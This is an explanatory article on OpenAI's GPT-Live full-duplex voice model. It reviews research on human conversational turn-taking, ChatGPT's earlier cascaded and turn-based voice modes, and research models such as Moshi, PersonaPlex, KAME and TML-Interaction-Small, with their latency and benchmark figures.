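# GPT-Live, the voice model OpenAI released for ChatGPT in July 2026

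## How people take turns in speech, and how ChatGPT did so from 2023 to 2025

GPT-Live is a family of voice models that OpenAI released on 8 July 2026 to run ChatGPT Voice, the feature for talking aloud with the company's chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the models as full-duplex, meaning that they can listen and speak at the same time, as people can on a telephone call. ChatGPT's earlier voice systems had to establish that the user had finished before they could start to answer, which is hard, although people do something similar all day without noticing.

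### The timing of human conversation

A turn is what one person says before another takes over, whether a single word or a long story. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), the sociologists Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson used tape recordings of ordinary talk to list facts that any theory of turns would have to fit. Overwhelmingly, one person talks at a time. Two people often talk at once, but only briefly. Most changes of speaker involve little or no gap or overlap. Unlike in a formal debate, nobody fixes the order or length of turns beforehand.

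The three also proposed rules for each point where a turn could end, such as the end of a phrase or sentence. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) sets them out. If the current speaker has picked the next one, for instance by asking them a question, that person should start. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone may start, and whoever does so first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue. If people follow these rules, pauses within a turn should be longer than gaps between speakers, because a speaker who continues after a pause has first left time for others to start. In large samples of conversation, these pauses are longer by about 140 milliseconds on average.

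The gaps between turns are very short. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, and found that speakers of all ten avoid overlap and keep silence between turns to a minimum. Answers to yes/no questions came 208 milliseconds after the question on average, according to a summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469. Signers typically leave the same gap of about a fifth of a second, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*.

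The gap between turns is typically a fifth of a second, but it varies. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages that found an average of only 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* describes longer gaps in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, where about half of all silences last more than 0.9 seconds and answers follow questions after an average of 0.75 seconds. The average for answers comes from 62 question-and-answer pairs, and the methods differ too much from those of Stivers and colleagues for a direct comparison. Still, a pause that sounds like hesitation in one community may be ordinary in another.

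People often overlap when they talk, but only briefly. Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 telephone conversations in English, about 38 hours in all. One person was speaking 77% of the time, nobody 19.2%, and both 3.8%. Some overlap occurred in 30% of the changes of speaker, and half of these overlaps lasted less than about 205 milliseconds. When Levinson and Torreira looked closely at a sample of 200 overlaps, they found a backchannel or a brief word of agreement in 73% of them. A backchannel is a short sign of listening, such as "mm hm" or "yeah", that the listener makes without trying to take over. So most overlaps are not attempts to make the first speaker stop.

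### Why a short gap means prediction

Speech takes longer to prepare than the usual gap between turns allows. A person who sees a picture needs about 600 milliseconds to start saying its name. Levinson and Torreira reproduce estimates that divide this time into 175 milliseconds for deciding what to say, 75 for finding the word, 80 for retrieving its sounds, 125 for dividing it into syllables and 145 for preparing the mouth to move. Describing a simple scene in a sentence takes about 1,500 milliseconds. If a reply starts 200 milliseconds after the other person stops, the listener must have begun preparing even a one-word answer about 400 milliseconds before the end of the turn, and a sentence about 1,300 milliseconds before it. The average unbroken stretch of speech in the telephone data lasted 1,680 milliseconds, so a listener with a full sentence to say would have to start preparing it soon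 after the other person began speaking.

Some researchers have objected to this picture because 41% to 45% of the intervals between speakers in the conversations they studied were longer than 200 milliseconds, which they took to be long enough for a listener to hear the silence and react. Levinson and Torreira reply that a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise silence, since consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silent stretches of up to 180 milliseconds. The listener then needs another 200 to produce even a single prepared vowel, or 350 to choose between two prepared responses. Reacting to silence would therefore take 400 to 550 milliseconds, but 70% to 82% of real responses arrive within 500.

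An experiment supports their conclusion but suggests that their estimate is somewhat too slow. In *Vocal reaction times to speech offsets*, 23 Dutch speakers had to say "ja" as fast as they could when a speech-like sound stopped. When the sound lacked the changes in melody and rhythm that normally signal an ending, they took 283 milliseconds on average, and only 3% of their responses took less than 200. They knew beforehand which word they would say, so anyone who also has to think of an answer will be slower.

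More direct evidence comes from a quiz that Levinson and Torreira describe, in which Bögels and colleagues recorded contestants' brain activity. Some questions gave the clue to the answer, such as the number 007, near the start, and others only at the end. Signs of speech planning appeared within half a second of the clue, even when the question had a second or more left. The contestants then held their answers back. In another experiment, Dutch listeners pressed a button when they thought a question was over. They responded about 100 milliseconds after the end when the last words carried the closing intonation of a question, and about 400 milliseconds after it when that intonation was missing. Together, these results suggest that listeners grasp the gist early, prepare a reply, and release it when they hear cues that the turn is about to end. Silence plays a small part, mostly as a fallback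 cue.

Long silences in conversation carry meaning, since gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to precede refusals and other unwelcome answers. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone caller who asks whether somebody will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers his own question, "Probably not." People may well make allowances for a machine, but anyone used to human timing will notice its latency, the delay between an event, such as the user falling silent, and the system's audible response.

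### The first system, 2023: three models in a row

OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak*, dated 25 September 2023, announced ChatGPT's first voice conversations, for paying Plus and Enterprise users on iPhones and Android phones. Users could choose from five voices made with professional actors. OpenAI later named the system Standard Voice Mode. It was a cascaded voice system, a chain of three models, each working from the output of the one before.

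When a user sighed and said "Great, it's raining again," the system first had to decide that the user had finished speaking. Then Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, turned the recording into text. This kept the words but lost nearly everything else, including the sigh, the sour tone, and any second person talking in the room. The language model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, received a line of text that could equally have been sincere, and wrote a reply. Finally, a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. Because the language model could produce only text, it could not laugh, sing or sound sympathetic. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which announced this system's successor, describes these shortcomings.

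The chain was also slow. OpenAI reported an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, the latter being 27 times the typical human gap. The larger language model probably caused all of the extra 2.6 seconds, since the first and last models in the chain were likely the same in both cases.

Newer text models do not seem to have removed this delay. In July 2026 the company Agora timed ChatGPT's voice modes by playing recorded sentences to an iPhone 13 through an artificial mouth. Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) puts Standard Voice Mode at about five seconds per turn. Agora sells networking for live audio and discloses its interest in the subject. The figure is rough, since Agora used one phone, one account and 30 trials per condition, but even a large error would leave the delay much longer than a normal pause between speakers.

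### Advanced Voice Mode: one model for sound

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that uses a single neural network to take in and produce text, images and sound. The voice system based on it became Advanced Voice Mode. Because the network processed audio directly, it could detect tone and background sounds, and it could laugh or sing. It was also much quicker, because it didn't have to wait for a transcript or read text aloud as a separate step. OpenAI reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds and a minimum of 232, and compared this with human conversation.

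The demonstration set off a dispute over one voice's resemblance to the actress Scarlett Johansson's. In June, OpenAI postponed the first small test of the new voice mode by a month, citing safety. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays full rollout of ChatGPT's new voice mode until fall*, the company now planned to start the test in late July and give all Plus subscribers access in the autumn.

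On a real phone, Agora measured a median delay of about 1.3 seconds between the end of the user's speech and the first audible sound of the reply, much longer than OpenAI's figure of 320 milliseconds. In the slowest tenth of trials, the delay was at least 2.3 seconds. Both companies' figures may be accurate, because OpenAI did not specify when it started timing, while Agora's measurement includes delays from the network and the phone's playback, as well as any silence before the system began to work on an answer.

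That silence was by design. Advanced Voice Mode was a turn-based voice model, one that processes speech directly but starts to answer only once the user's turn is judged to be over. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), written by two OpenAI engineers after the launch of GPT-Live, traces this design to text chat. A language model built for text takes in a complete message and returns a complete answer, and the user marks the end of the message by pressing a key. Speech has no such marker, so the older voice systems relied on a turn detector, a small separate model or rule that estimates, largely from silence, whether the user has finished. Putting all the sound into one network removed two of the hand-overs in the chain, but the large model still couldn't start until the turn detector had decided that the user was done.

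A human listener composes a reply while the other person is still speaking and then waits for the cue to speak, so most of the preparation adds no delay. A turn-based system first made sure that the user had finished and only then composed its reply, so the user had to wait for both steps.

At the May 2024 demonstration, GPT-4o stopped talking when the presenter spoke over it, which TechSpot described as graceful. But ChatGPT's voice modes also reacted to sounds that were not attempts to interrupt. When Agora played background speech while the system was talking, Advanced Voice Mode stopped in 20 of 30 trials and Standard Voice Mode in all 30. Backchannels such as a murmured "mhmm" make up much of the overlap in human conversation, but Agora's engineers noticed, without measuring it, that both modes would treat an "mhmm" as a new turn and change the subject.

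### The turn detector's trade-off

Uberti and Malkani write that if the detector decides too soon that the user has finished, the system cuts the user off, and if it decides too late, the reply feels sluggish. Outside developers can adjust a similar detector in OpenAI's API, the interface through which they build its models into their products. OpenAI's manual for that feature, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, describes a default version that uses silence to detect the end of a turn. One setting determines how loud a sound must be to count as speech. Another determines how long a silence must last to end the turn, and is 500 milliseconds in the sample configuration. ChatGPT's detector may have used different values.

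To illustrate the effect of such a setting, suppose a user asks for help planning a holiday and pauses mid-request to think three times, for 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2 seconds. The detector goes by silence alone, and the model starts speaking 0.32 seconds after the detector decides the user has finished. That figure is OpenAI's average response time for GPT-4o, which is assumed here to exclude the detector's wait.

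| Silence threshold | Pause of 0.4 s | Pause of 0.7 s | Pause of 1.2 s | Wait added to every reply | Silence before every reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | keeps listening | ends the turn | ends the turn | 0.5 s | 0.82 s |
| 1.0 s | keeps listening | keeps listening | ends the turn | 1.0 s | 1.32 s |

The system interrupts the speaker during two of the three pauses with the shorter threshold, and during one with the longer. The longer threshold also adds half a second before every reply, including replies to people who never hesitate. The system would wait through all three pauses only if the threshold exceeded 1.2 seconds, and then even an answer to "What time is it?" would come more than a second and a half late.

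The cut-ins also feel different to the user. With a threshold of 0.5 seconds, the voice starts 0.82 seconds after the user falls silent. In the 1.2-second pause, it interrupts a user who was about to go on. After the 0.7-second pause, the user has already been speaking again for 0.12 seconds when the voice starts, so the two talk over each other. The system can stop at once, but by then it has begun to answer half a request.

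No threshold solves the problem, because the length of a silence is poor evidence that someone has finished speaking. Research on human timing shows that pauses within a turn are, on average, longer than the gaps between speakers. People judge whether a turn is over from the words and intonation before the silence.

OpenAI's manual describes a second detector, available to developers, that partly achieves this. It estimates from the user's words how likely the user is to be done and sets the waiting time accordingly, so a sentence trailing off in "ummm" gets a longer wait than a definite statement. With this detector, the model in the example above might wait through the 1.2-second pause and still answer the question about the time promptly. However, the detector is still a separate component that decides only when the user's turn has ended, and the large model has to wait for that decision.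 Meanwhile, research groups were building voice models without a turn detector.

### Fewer interruptions, and an ageing model

By early 2025, Advanced Voice Mode was well known for interrupting users needlessly. Neowin's *OpenAI announces new improvements for ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* reports that OpenAI had earlier advised iPhone owners to turn on Voice Isolation, a setting that filters out surrounding noise. In late March 2025, OpenAI changed the system itself and promised all users time to pause and gather their thoughts, according to the announcement reproduced in iClarified's *ChatGPT Voice Mode Now Interrupts You Less [Video]* (2025). Paying users also got a more engaging, direct and concise voice.

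Manuka Stratta, a researcher at OpenAI, demonstrated the change in a video by speaking slowly and leaving deliberate silences. Disotto, who had not yet tried the update, reports in TechRadar's *Talking to ChatGPT just got better* that the model waited through the long pauses and answered at the end. Either a longer silence threshold or a detector that paid more attention to words would produce that result, and a single demonstration is not enough to distinguish them. OpenAI's own description of Advanced Voice Mode from July 2026, sixteen months later, is better evidence of how far the change went. According to OpenAI, a brief pause or background noise could still pass for the end of a turn and make the model interrupt. The update seems to have moved the system to a better point on the same trade-off.

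The next update, in June 2025, changed how the voice sounded. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Voice just got a huge upgrade* lists the improvements for paying users as subtler intonation, a more realistic cadence, and emotional inflection, including sarcasm.

Timing was not the only thing users wanted from a voice, and some chose the older Standard Voice Mode despite its delays of several seconds. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire that mode on 9 September and keep only the faster, more expressive advanced version, under the name ChatGPT Voice. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* describes people who preferred the older voice and its approach, and who called it calm and grounded. OpenAI then reversed its decision and kept both modes, as Android Sage's *ChatGPT Standard & Advanced Voice Mode To Stay, Reverts After Feedback* (2025) reported in mid-September.

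Another advantage of the old chain, which grew with time, was that OpenAI could replace the ordinary text model in the middle whenever it had a better one. By July 2026 the company was showing Standard Voice Mode with GPT-5.5 Instant, a current model. In Advanced Voice Mode, one network handled speech input, reasoning and speech output, so making it more intelligent required a new speech model, and for a long time none came.

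In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on an older model. When asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which placed it in the generation of GPT-4o. Willison thought that many people didn't realize this, because they naturally expect the AI they can talk to will be the smartest. In *Introducing GPT‑Live*, published the day GPT-Live appeared, Willison (2026) wrote that he had mostly stopped using voice mode because the model was old and relatively weak, and no longer much good as a brainstorming partner; he did not cite interruptions as a reason.

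OpenAI may have neglected voice for commercial reasons as well. The April post quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called Advanced Voice Mode "slightly orphaned" and contrasted its poor answers to simple questions with OpenAI's best coding model, which could work alone for an hour on a large program. He said developers put most of their effort into coding because it offers clear tests of success to train on and earns more from business customers. This fits the technical explanation, since a company is less likely to train a new speech model for a product that is not its priority. OpenAI's executives had acknowledged the shortcoming by the July launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), and the new voice models would pass users' queries to the company's latest text models.

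## Research models that listen while they speak, 2024 to mid-2026

In July 2024, two months after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, the French laboratory Kyutai presented Moshi, a voice assistant with no turn detector. Kyutai published the model's weights and a technical report later that year, according to The Decoder's *Kyutai releases Moshi an open source conversational AI assistant* (2024). Moshi is now old and rather weak, but its report is still useful because it explains in detail how a system can listen and speak at once, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable about GPT-Live.

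*D2* (2026), a paper on converting turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones, defines the difference by how each kind of model divides a conversation. Both treat it as a series of pairs (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂) and so on, where X is a piece of the user's sound and Y is the model's output, which depends on that piece and everything before it. X is a complete user turn in a turn-based model and a short slice of sound in a full-duplex model, where Y may be speech or silence. Because a clock sets the slices, a full-duplex model can act without the end of a turn being detected first.

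### Turning sound into tokens

A language model works with tokens, which are items from a fixed list. Text breaks up into tokens easily, but sound is a continuous wave. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a codec called Mimi, a network that compresses sound into tokens and turns them back into sound.

Mimi takes in 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and cuts them into audio frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 frames per second. It describes each frame with eight tokens, each chosen from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, one choice takes 11 bits, and the bit rate is:

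8 tokens × 11 bits × 12.5 frames per second = 1,100 bits per second

An uncompressed recording with 16 bits per measurement would need 384,000 bits per second, about 350 times as many as Mimi uses. Twenty listeners compared Mimi's output with the original recordings and gave it 81 out of 100 for similarity. They gave the originals 90.6.

One of the eight tokens mainly captures what someone is saying. Défossez and colleagues trained it to imitate the output of WavLM, an existing speech model that uses the sound both before and after a given moment. Mimi has to work live, so it learned to approximate that output from past sound alone. The other seven tokens capture the voice, the tone and the background noise. The first gives a rough version, and each later one encodes the error that remains.

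### Two streams of sound and one of text

Moshi's main network started as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that Kyutai had trained for the purpose. For every frame, the network handles 17 tokens: eight for the user's sound, eight for Moshi's sound, and one for text. Because the user and Moshi have separate streams, both streams can continue when speech overlaps, without special treatment.

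A network of that size could not produce all these tokens one at a time and keep up with a conversation. Even one voice requires 100 sound tokens per second, and five minutes of it would take 30,000 steps. Moshi therefore divides the work between two networks. The large one runs once per frame and condenses everything so far into a single list of numbers. A small network of six layers then produces the frame's tokens in order, each depending on that list and on the tokens already produced for the frame:

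P(frame) = P(token 1 | past) × P(token 2 | past, token 1) × … × P(token 17 | past, tokens 1 to 16)

The last eight of these are predictions of the user's sound. During a live conversation, the system replaces them with what the microphone picked up. But the model learned to predict the other speaker in training, and this plausibly helps with timing, as it does for people.

Moshi produces sound tokens in every 80-millisecond frame, whether or not it is talking. When it stays quiet, the tokens decode into a nearly silent wave, which Défossez and colleagues call "natural silence". Silence is therefore one of the model's possible outputs in each frame.

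As it talks, Moshi writes a transcript of its own speech into the text stream, a method Défossez and colleagues call Inner Monologue. When a word begins, its text goes into the stream, and the frames until the next word get a padding token, which means "no new text". In English conversation, about 65% of the text tokens are padding. A special end-of-padding token comes just before each new word, so the model predicts that a word is about to start before it predicts which word. Developers can make Moshi start talking immediately by inserting this token.

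The text token comes first in each frame, so the sound that follows depends on it. Inner Monologue roughly tripled the share of spoken questions that Moshi answered correctly in three test sets, from 9.2% to 26.6% in Web Questions, from 21% to 62.3% in Llama Questions and from 7.3% to 22.8% in TriviaQA. It adds one token to each frame. Moshi doesn't transcribe the user's speech, because doing so live would have been difficult and would have required a separate speech recogniser.

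Moshi's design gives it a theoretical minimum latency of 160 milliseconds. It needs 80 milliseconds to collect a frame of the user's sound. It needs another 80 because it produces the seven tokens for fine detail one frame later than the token for content, a delay that made the speech more intelligible. Défossez and colleagues report a latency of 200 milliseconds in practice. Latency here means the shortest time in which something Moshi hears can affect what the user hears, so it isn't directly comparable with the delay before a full answer.

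### One second of conversation

In this invented example, a user asks "Is the museum open?" and Moshi answers "Yes, until six." The table starts with the last word of the question, and its steps follow the published design.

| Frame | Time (ms) | User's stream | Moshi's text | Moshi's sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0–80 | "open" begins | padding | near silence |
| 2 | 80–160 | "open" continues | padding | near silence |
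| 3 | 160–240 | "open" ends | padding | near silence |
| 4 | 240–320 | silence | padding | near silence |
| 5 | 320–400 | silence | end of padding | near silence |
| 6 | 400–480 | silence | "yes" | "yes" begins |
| 7 | 480–560 | silence | padding | "yes" continues |
| 8 | 560–640 | silence | end of padding | "yes" ends |
| 9 | 640–720 | silence | "until" | "until" begins |
| 10 | 720–800 | silence | padding | "until" continues |
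| 11 | 800–880 | "mhmm" begins | end of padding | "until" ends |
| 12 | 880–960 | "mhmm" ends | "six" | "six" begins |
| 13 | 960–1,040 | silence | padding | "six" continues |

By frame 5, the model has received the end of the question and only 80 milliseconds of silence, in frames 1 to 4. But the words and intonation make it likely that the question is over, so the model produces the end-of-padding token in frame 5 and starts its answer in frame 6.

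Playback runs one frame behind the table because the detail tokens for frame 6 arrive only with frame 7. The user starts to hear "yes" at about 480 milliseconds, 240 milliseconds after the question ends, or perhaps 280 with the extra delay Moshi shows in practice. That is close to the human average. A turn detector with a half-second threshold would not yet have registered the end of the question.

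In frames 11 and 12, the user murmurs "mhmm" while Moshi is speaking. The murmur enters the user's stream like any other sound, and Moshi continues because people in its training data usually keep talking after a backchannel. If the user had said "wait", that would have entered the same stream, but Moshi would have been more likely to output near silence in the following frames. No separate component has to classify the sound as an interruption.

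### What Moshi learned about turns

Kyutai wrote no turn-taking rules for Moshi, so the model had to learn when to speak from recordings. Its audio training began with 7 million hours of sound, in which all the speakers shared one stream. Kyutai then used software to separate one speaker from the rest, but this produced conversations without overlap, in which the inactive speaker was perfectly silent. To train the model on real overlap, Kyutai used Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each caller on a separate channel. The last stage used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant. In some of these, Kyutai mixed a faint, delayed copy of Moshi's voice into the user's stream so that the model would learn to cope with its own echo from a loudspeaker.

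To check the result, Défossez and colleagues had Moshi generate both sides of telephone conversations. The dialogues contained 4.1 seconds of overlap and 4.5 seconds of gaps between speakers, compared with 3.3 and 4.2 in real calls. (These are probably seconds per minute, since the totals add up to about a minute.) A cascaded system in an earlier study had produced no overlap. With a lower randomness setting, however, Moshi's gaps grew to 12.5 seconds and its overlap shrank to 1.2.

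Moshi had learned how much overlap a conversation contains, but apparently not when to stay silent. When Nvidia's researchers later tested it on recordings in which a speaker paused mid-turn, it started talking in 98% of the pauses.

### PersonaPlex, and better timing through training

Those tests appear in *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that Nvidia released in January 2026. PersonaPlex keeps Moshi's architecture and starts from its weights, but adds control over the voice and the role, both of which were fixed in Moshi. Before a conversation starts, the system places a short voice sample in the model's own sound stream and a written role in its text stream. The role might include an insurance agent's name, employer and price list. The model then continues in that voice and role, much as a text model continues a prompt.

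The training data for the main experiments was synthetic. Language models wrote about 145,000 dialogues, mostly customer service calls, and text-to-speech systems turned them into 2,250 hours of audio. For part of the data, Roy and colleagues joined separately generated turns, sometimes overlapping them so that one speaker cut into the other. Training took only six hours on eight graphics processors. For the version it released, Nvidia added 1,217 hours of real telephone calls from the Fisher corpus and replaced the synthetic voices.

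The next table gives results from Full-Duplex-Bench, which uses recorded situations to test the timing of voice models. The first three columns of figures count unwanted speech, so lower is better.

| Model | Starts talking in a pause, synthetic speech | Starts talking in a pause, real conversation | Takes over when a backchannel would do | Answers after a finished turn | Delay of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
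| Moshi | 98.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 94.1% | 0.27 s |
| PersonaPlex, experimental | 58.4% | 66.2% | 32.7% | 99.2% | 0.07 s |
| PersonaPlex, released | 35.8% | 43.1% | 27.3% | 90.8% | 0.17 s |
| Google's Gemini | 25.5% | 31.0% | 9.1% | 65.5% | 1.30 s |

The released PersonaPlex speaks during far fewer pauses than Moshi and still answers in less than a fifth of a second. But it leaves 9% of finished turns unanswered, up from 1% in the experimental version. Gemini interrupts least, but is slow and doesn't respond to about a third of finished turns. So models without a turn detector still face a trade-off between interrupting and waiting too long.

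A full-duplex model still has to guess whether the user has finished, although *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article on GPT-Live in the newsletter The Batch, calls such guessing "redundant". The guess can now draw on everything the network has learned, and more training can improve it. The real telephone calls probably explain much of the progress between the two versions of PersonaPlex, but Nvidia changed the synthetic voices at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the calls.

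PersonaPlex also gave much better answers than Moshi. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated PersonaPlex's replies after interruptions 4.21 out of 5, against 0.77 for Moshi. In customer service roles, PersonaPlex scored 4.48, behind Gemini's 4.73. Human raters found its conversations about as natural as Gemini's. Its average rating was slightly higher (3.90 against 3.72), but the margins of error overlap.

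### Other ways to build full duplex

*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that full duplex describes how a system behaves, and that different architectures can achieve it. One way is a controller outside the speech model that decides when the model talks. Another is a predictor that reads the speech model's internal state. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) counts both as dedicated turn-taking mechanisms. In Moshi and PersonaPlex, by contrast, the model generates the timing as part of its output. Users might not be able to tell these designs apart, so the label "full-duplex" on a product reveals little about how it is built.

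Some models that generate their own timing make the choice between listening and speaking more explicit than Moshi does. The full-duplex version in the *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026) repeatedly produces a "listening only" token while the user has the turn, then another token at the end of the turn that switches it to speaking. It then works in groups of five tokens, one for text and four for sound, while still taking in the user's speech. To train it, the developers converted ordinary spoken dialogues into two channels and inserted interruptions and backchannels where they suited the meaning.

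*TurnGuide* (2025) interleaves text and speech turn by turn, so the words of a turn stay together. Moshi's text stream instead spreads the words out among padding tokens, placing them at the moments when the model speaks them.

Another approach is to convert a capable turn-based model, because training a good speech model from scratch is expensive. *D2* does this in two steps. The original model's audio encoder, which processes incoming sound, needs a complete recording, so a second encoder first learns to imitate it while receiving only 80 to 100 milliseconds of audio at a time. The model then learns full-duplex behaviour from example conversations. BayLing-Duplex, another 2026 system, converts a turn-based model called GLM-4-Voice.

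Long conversations remain a weakness. Moshi's context covers 3,000 frames, or four minutes, and PersonaPlex was trained on stretches of less than three minutes. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* warns that the problems in long sessions may go beyond forgetting and affect how the voice sounds and whether and when the model responds. Tests that use short clips would not reveal these problems.

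### Separating talking from thinking

Moshi's other weakness was knowledge. Helium, the text model it was built on, correctly answered 56.4% of the TriviaQA questions in writing, while Moshi correctly answered 22.8% in speech. Défossez and colleagues attribute part of the gap to long, oddly structured questions, which were rare in Moshi's conversational training data. More generally, Kuroki, Kubo and colleagues argue in *KAME* (2025) that a speech model has to use part of its capacity for tone, emotion and other features of sound, so a text model of the same size can hold more knowledge. Making the speech model larger helps only partly, because it must still keep up with the conversation. Several groups therefore used separate networks for talking and thinking.

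#### Qwen2.5-Omni

The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model with this division. One part, the Thinker, takes in text, sound, images and video and writes the reply as text. The other, the Talker, turns the reply into speech while the Thinker is still writing. The Talker receives the Thinker's internal representations of the words because it has to choose a tone before the sentence is complete. It also receives the exact words, because two words with similar meanings can have similar representations but sound quite different.

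The division preserved much of the text model's ability. On spoken versions of standard test questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 65.6% in general knowledge (MMLU) and 85.4% in school mathematics (GSM8K), up from 33.2% and 18.4% for its predecessor, Qwen2-Audio. Qwen2-7B, a text model that received the questions in writing, scored 69.3% and 82.3%. That comparison somewhat favors Qwen2.5-Omni, which was built on the newer and stronger Qwen2.5-7B. Speech also still clearly reduced the ability to follow detailed instructions, with Qwen2.5-Omni scoring 41.7% and the text model 53.3%.

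Qwen2.5-Omni does not solve the timing problem. Roy and colleagues had to add a turn detector before they could test it with interruptions, and it then took 2.74 seconds to respond. Its Thinker and Talker are also trained together. Kuroki and colleagues note that this makes it hard to replace the Thinker alone when a better one becomes available.

#### KAME

KAME, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, pairs a speech front end with a separate text model. The front end is a version of Moshi, which runs every 80 milliseconds and can start talking immediately, while a speech recogniser transcribes the user's words and sends the unfinished transcript to an ordinary text model. The text model drafts a reply from the transcript so far and writes a new draft as more words arrive. A follow-up paper, *Learning Natural Conversational Behavior in Tandem Speech-to-Speech Models with Randomized Guidance* (2026),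 reports that it does this twice a second. The drafts enter the front end through an additional stream, and the newest draft takes priority.

Recordings of people don't include such drafts, so Sakana simulated them. For the first half of a question, a language model predicted the reply without access to the real one. It was then given stronger and stronger hints as the question went on, and the final draft was the real reply. The front end could then learn to rely less on early drafts.

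Kuroki and colleagues compared the systems on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers another language model grades out of 10. They left out categories that do not suit speech, such as coding.

| System | Score | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moshi | 2.05 | 0.0 s |
| KAME with GPT-4.1 | 6.43 | 0.0 s |
| KAME with Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.23 | 0.0 s |
| Cascaded system with GPT-4.1 | 7.70 | 2.1 s |

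A median of zero means that in at least half of the sessions the system began to answer before the question was over. This early start is also KAME's main problem, because KAME often begins to speak before it has received the knowledge it needs from the text model. When the researchers graded the text model's last draft by itself, it scored 7.79, about the same as the cascaded system. KAME can correct itself mid-answer, but the grader penalised the resulting repetitions. Forcing it to wait a little improved the score.

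The second row of KAME results shows that Sakana could switch the back end to an Anthropic model with little loss, even though it had mainly used a small OpenAI model in training. With this design, a company can upgrade the back-end model without training a new voice model. *Context Spanning* (2026) cites Kyutai's Moshi-RAG, which also uses outside help, retrieving knowledge in parallel with the conversation.

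#### TML-Interaction-Small

In May 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab presented a much larger system that combined full duplex with a separate reasoner. The company's *Interaction Models* describes TML-Interaction-Small as having 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at any one time. The model works in "micro-turns", repeatedly taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and then producing 200 milliseconds of output. Unlike Moshi, which handles its streams side by side, it alternates between input and output in a single sequence. The slices are short enough that the user experiences them as simultaneous.

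When a task needs more thought, this foreground model passes it to a background model, along with the whole conversation so far. It keeps talking to the user in the meantime and, as results arrive, works them into the conversation at a suitable moment. GPT-Live delegates to its backend model in broadly the same way.

Working by the clock also lets TML-Interaction-Small carry out requests that a turn-based model can't, such as reminding a user to breathe every four seconds or counting push-ups done in front of the camera. A turn-based model would agree and then stay silent until the user spoke again, whereas TML-Interaction-Small gets a new chance to speak five times a second.

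Thinking Machines compared its model with commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. These are some of the results, with the rivals at their fastest settings:

| Model | Delay before answering | Handling of interruptions, backchannels and other voices (out of 100) | Spoken reasoning (BigBench Audio) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 75.7%, or 96.5% with the background model |
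| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 71.8% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 71.3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Omni | 2.14 s | 39.0 | 73.0% |

The last column shows what the background model contributes, about 21 percentage points. OpenAI's and Google's models reached the same level when they had time to reason, but then took 1.63 and 0.94 seconds to answer in the delay test. The middle column is harder to interpret because the company chose tests of exactly the behaviour it had designed for, and left smaller full-duplex models such as PersonaPlex out of the table. Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, sees a real technical advance in the system, but also ideas that were not new and some "slightly-questionable benchmark gaming".

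*Built-In Conversational Interactivity*, another article in The Batch, reported that the system was still in testing, with a release planned for later in the year. Thinking Machines listed long sessions and poor internet connections as unsolved problems, and said its larger models were too slow for live conversation.

### Commercial voice products in mid-2026

Google's Gemini Live was probably the closest rival to ChatGPT Voice. When GPT-Live came out, Gemini Live offered continuous conversation, and it also had camera and screen sharing, which GPT-Live lacked at launch. Google had updated the technology in March, when Fortin and Schaeff (2026) announced a new model for developers in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, the model accepts text, images, sound and video, and supports web search and a reasoning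 mode.

Google's interface for developers still organised conversations around detected speech. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one developer explains that the start of any detected sound interrupts the model by default. The model's own voice could trigger this by leaking back through the microphone. The developer had switched off automatic detection and was marking the start and end of each user turn manually. Google's consumer app may have worked differently, but developers had a fast turn-based system that allowed interruptions.

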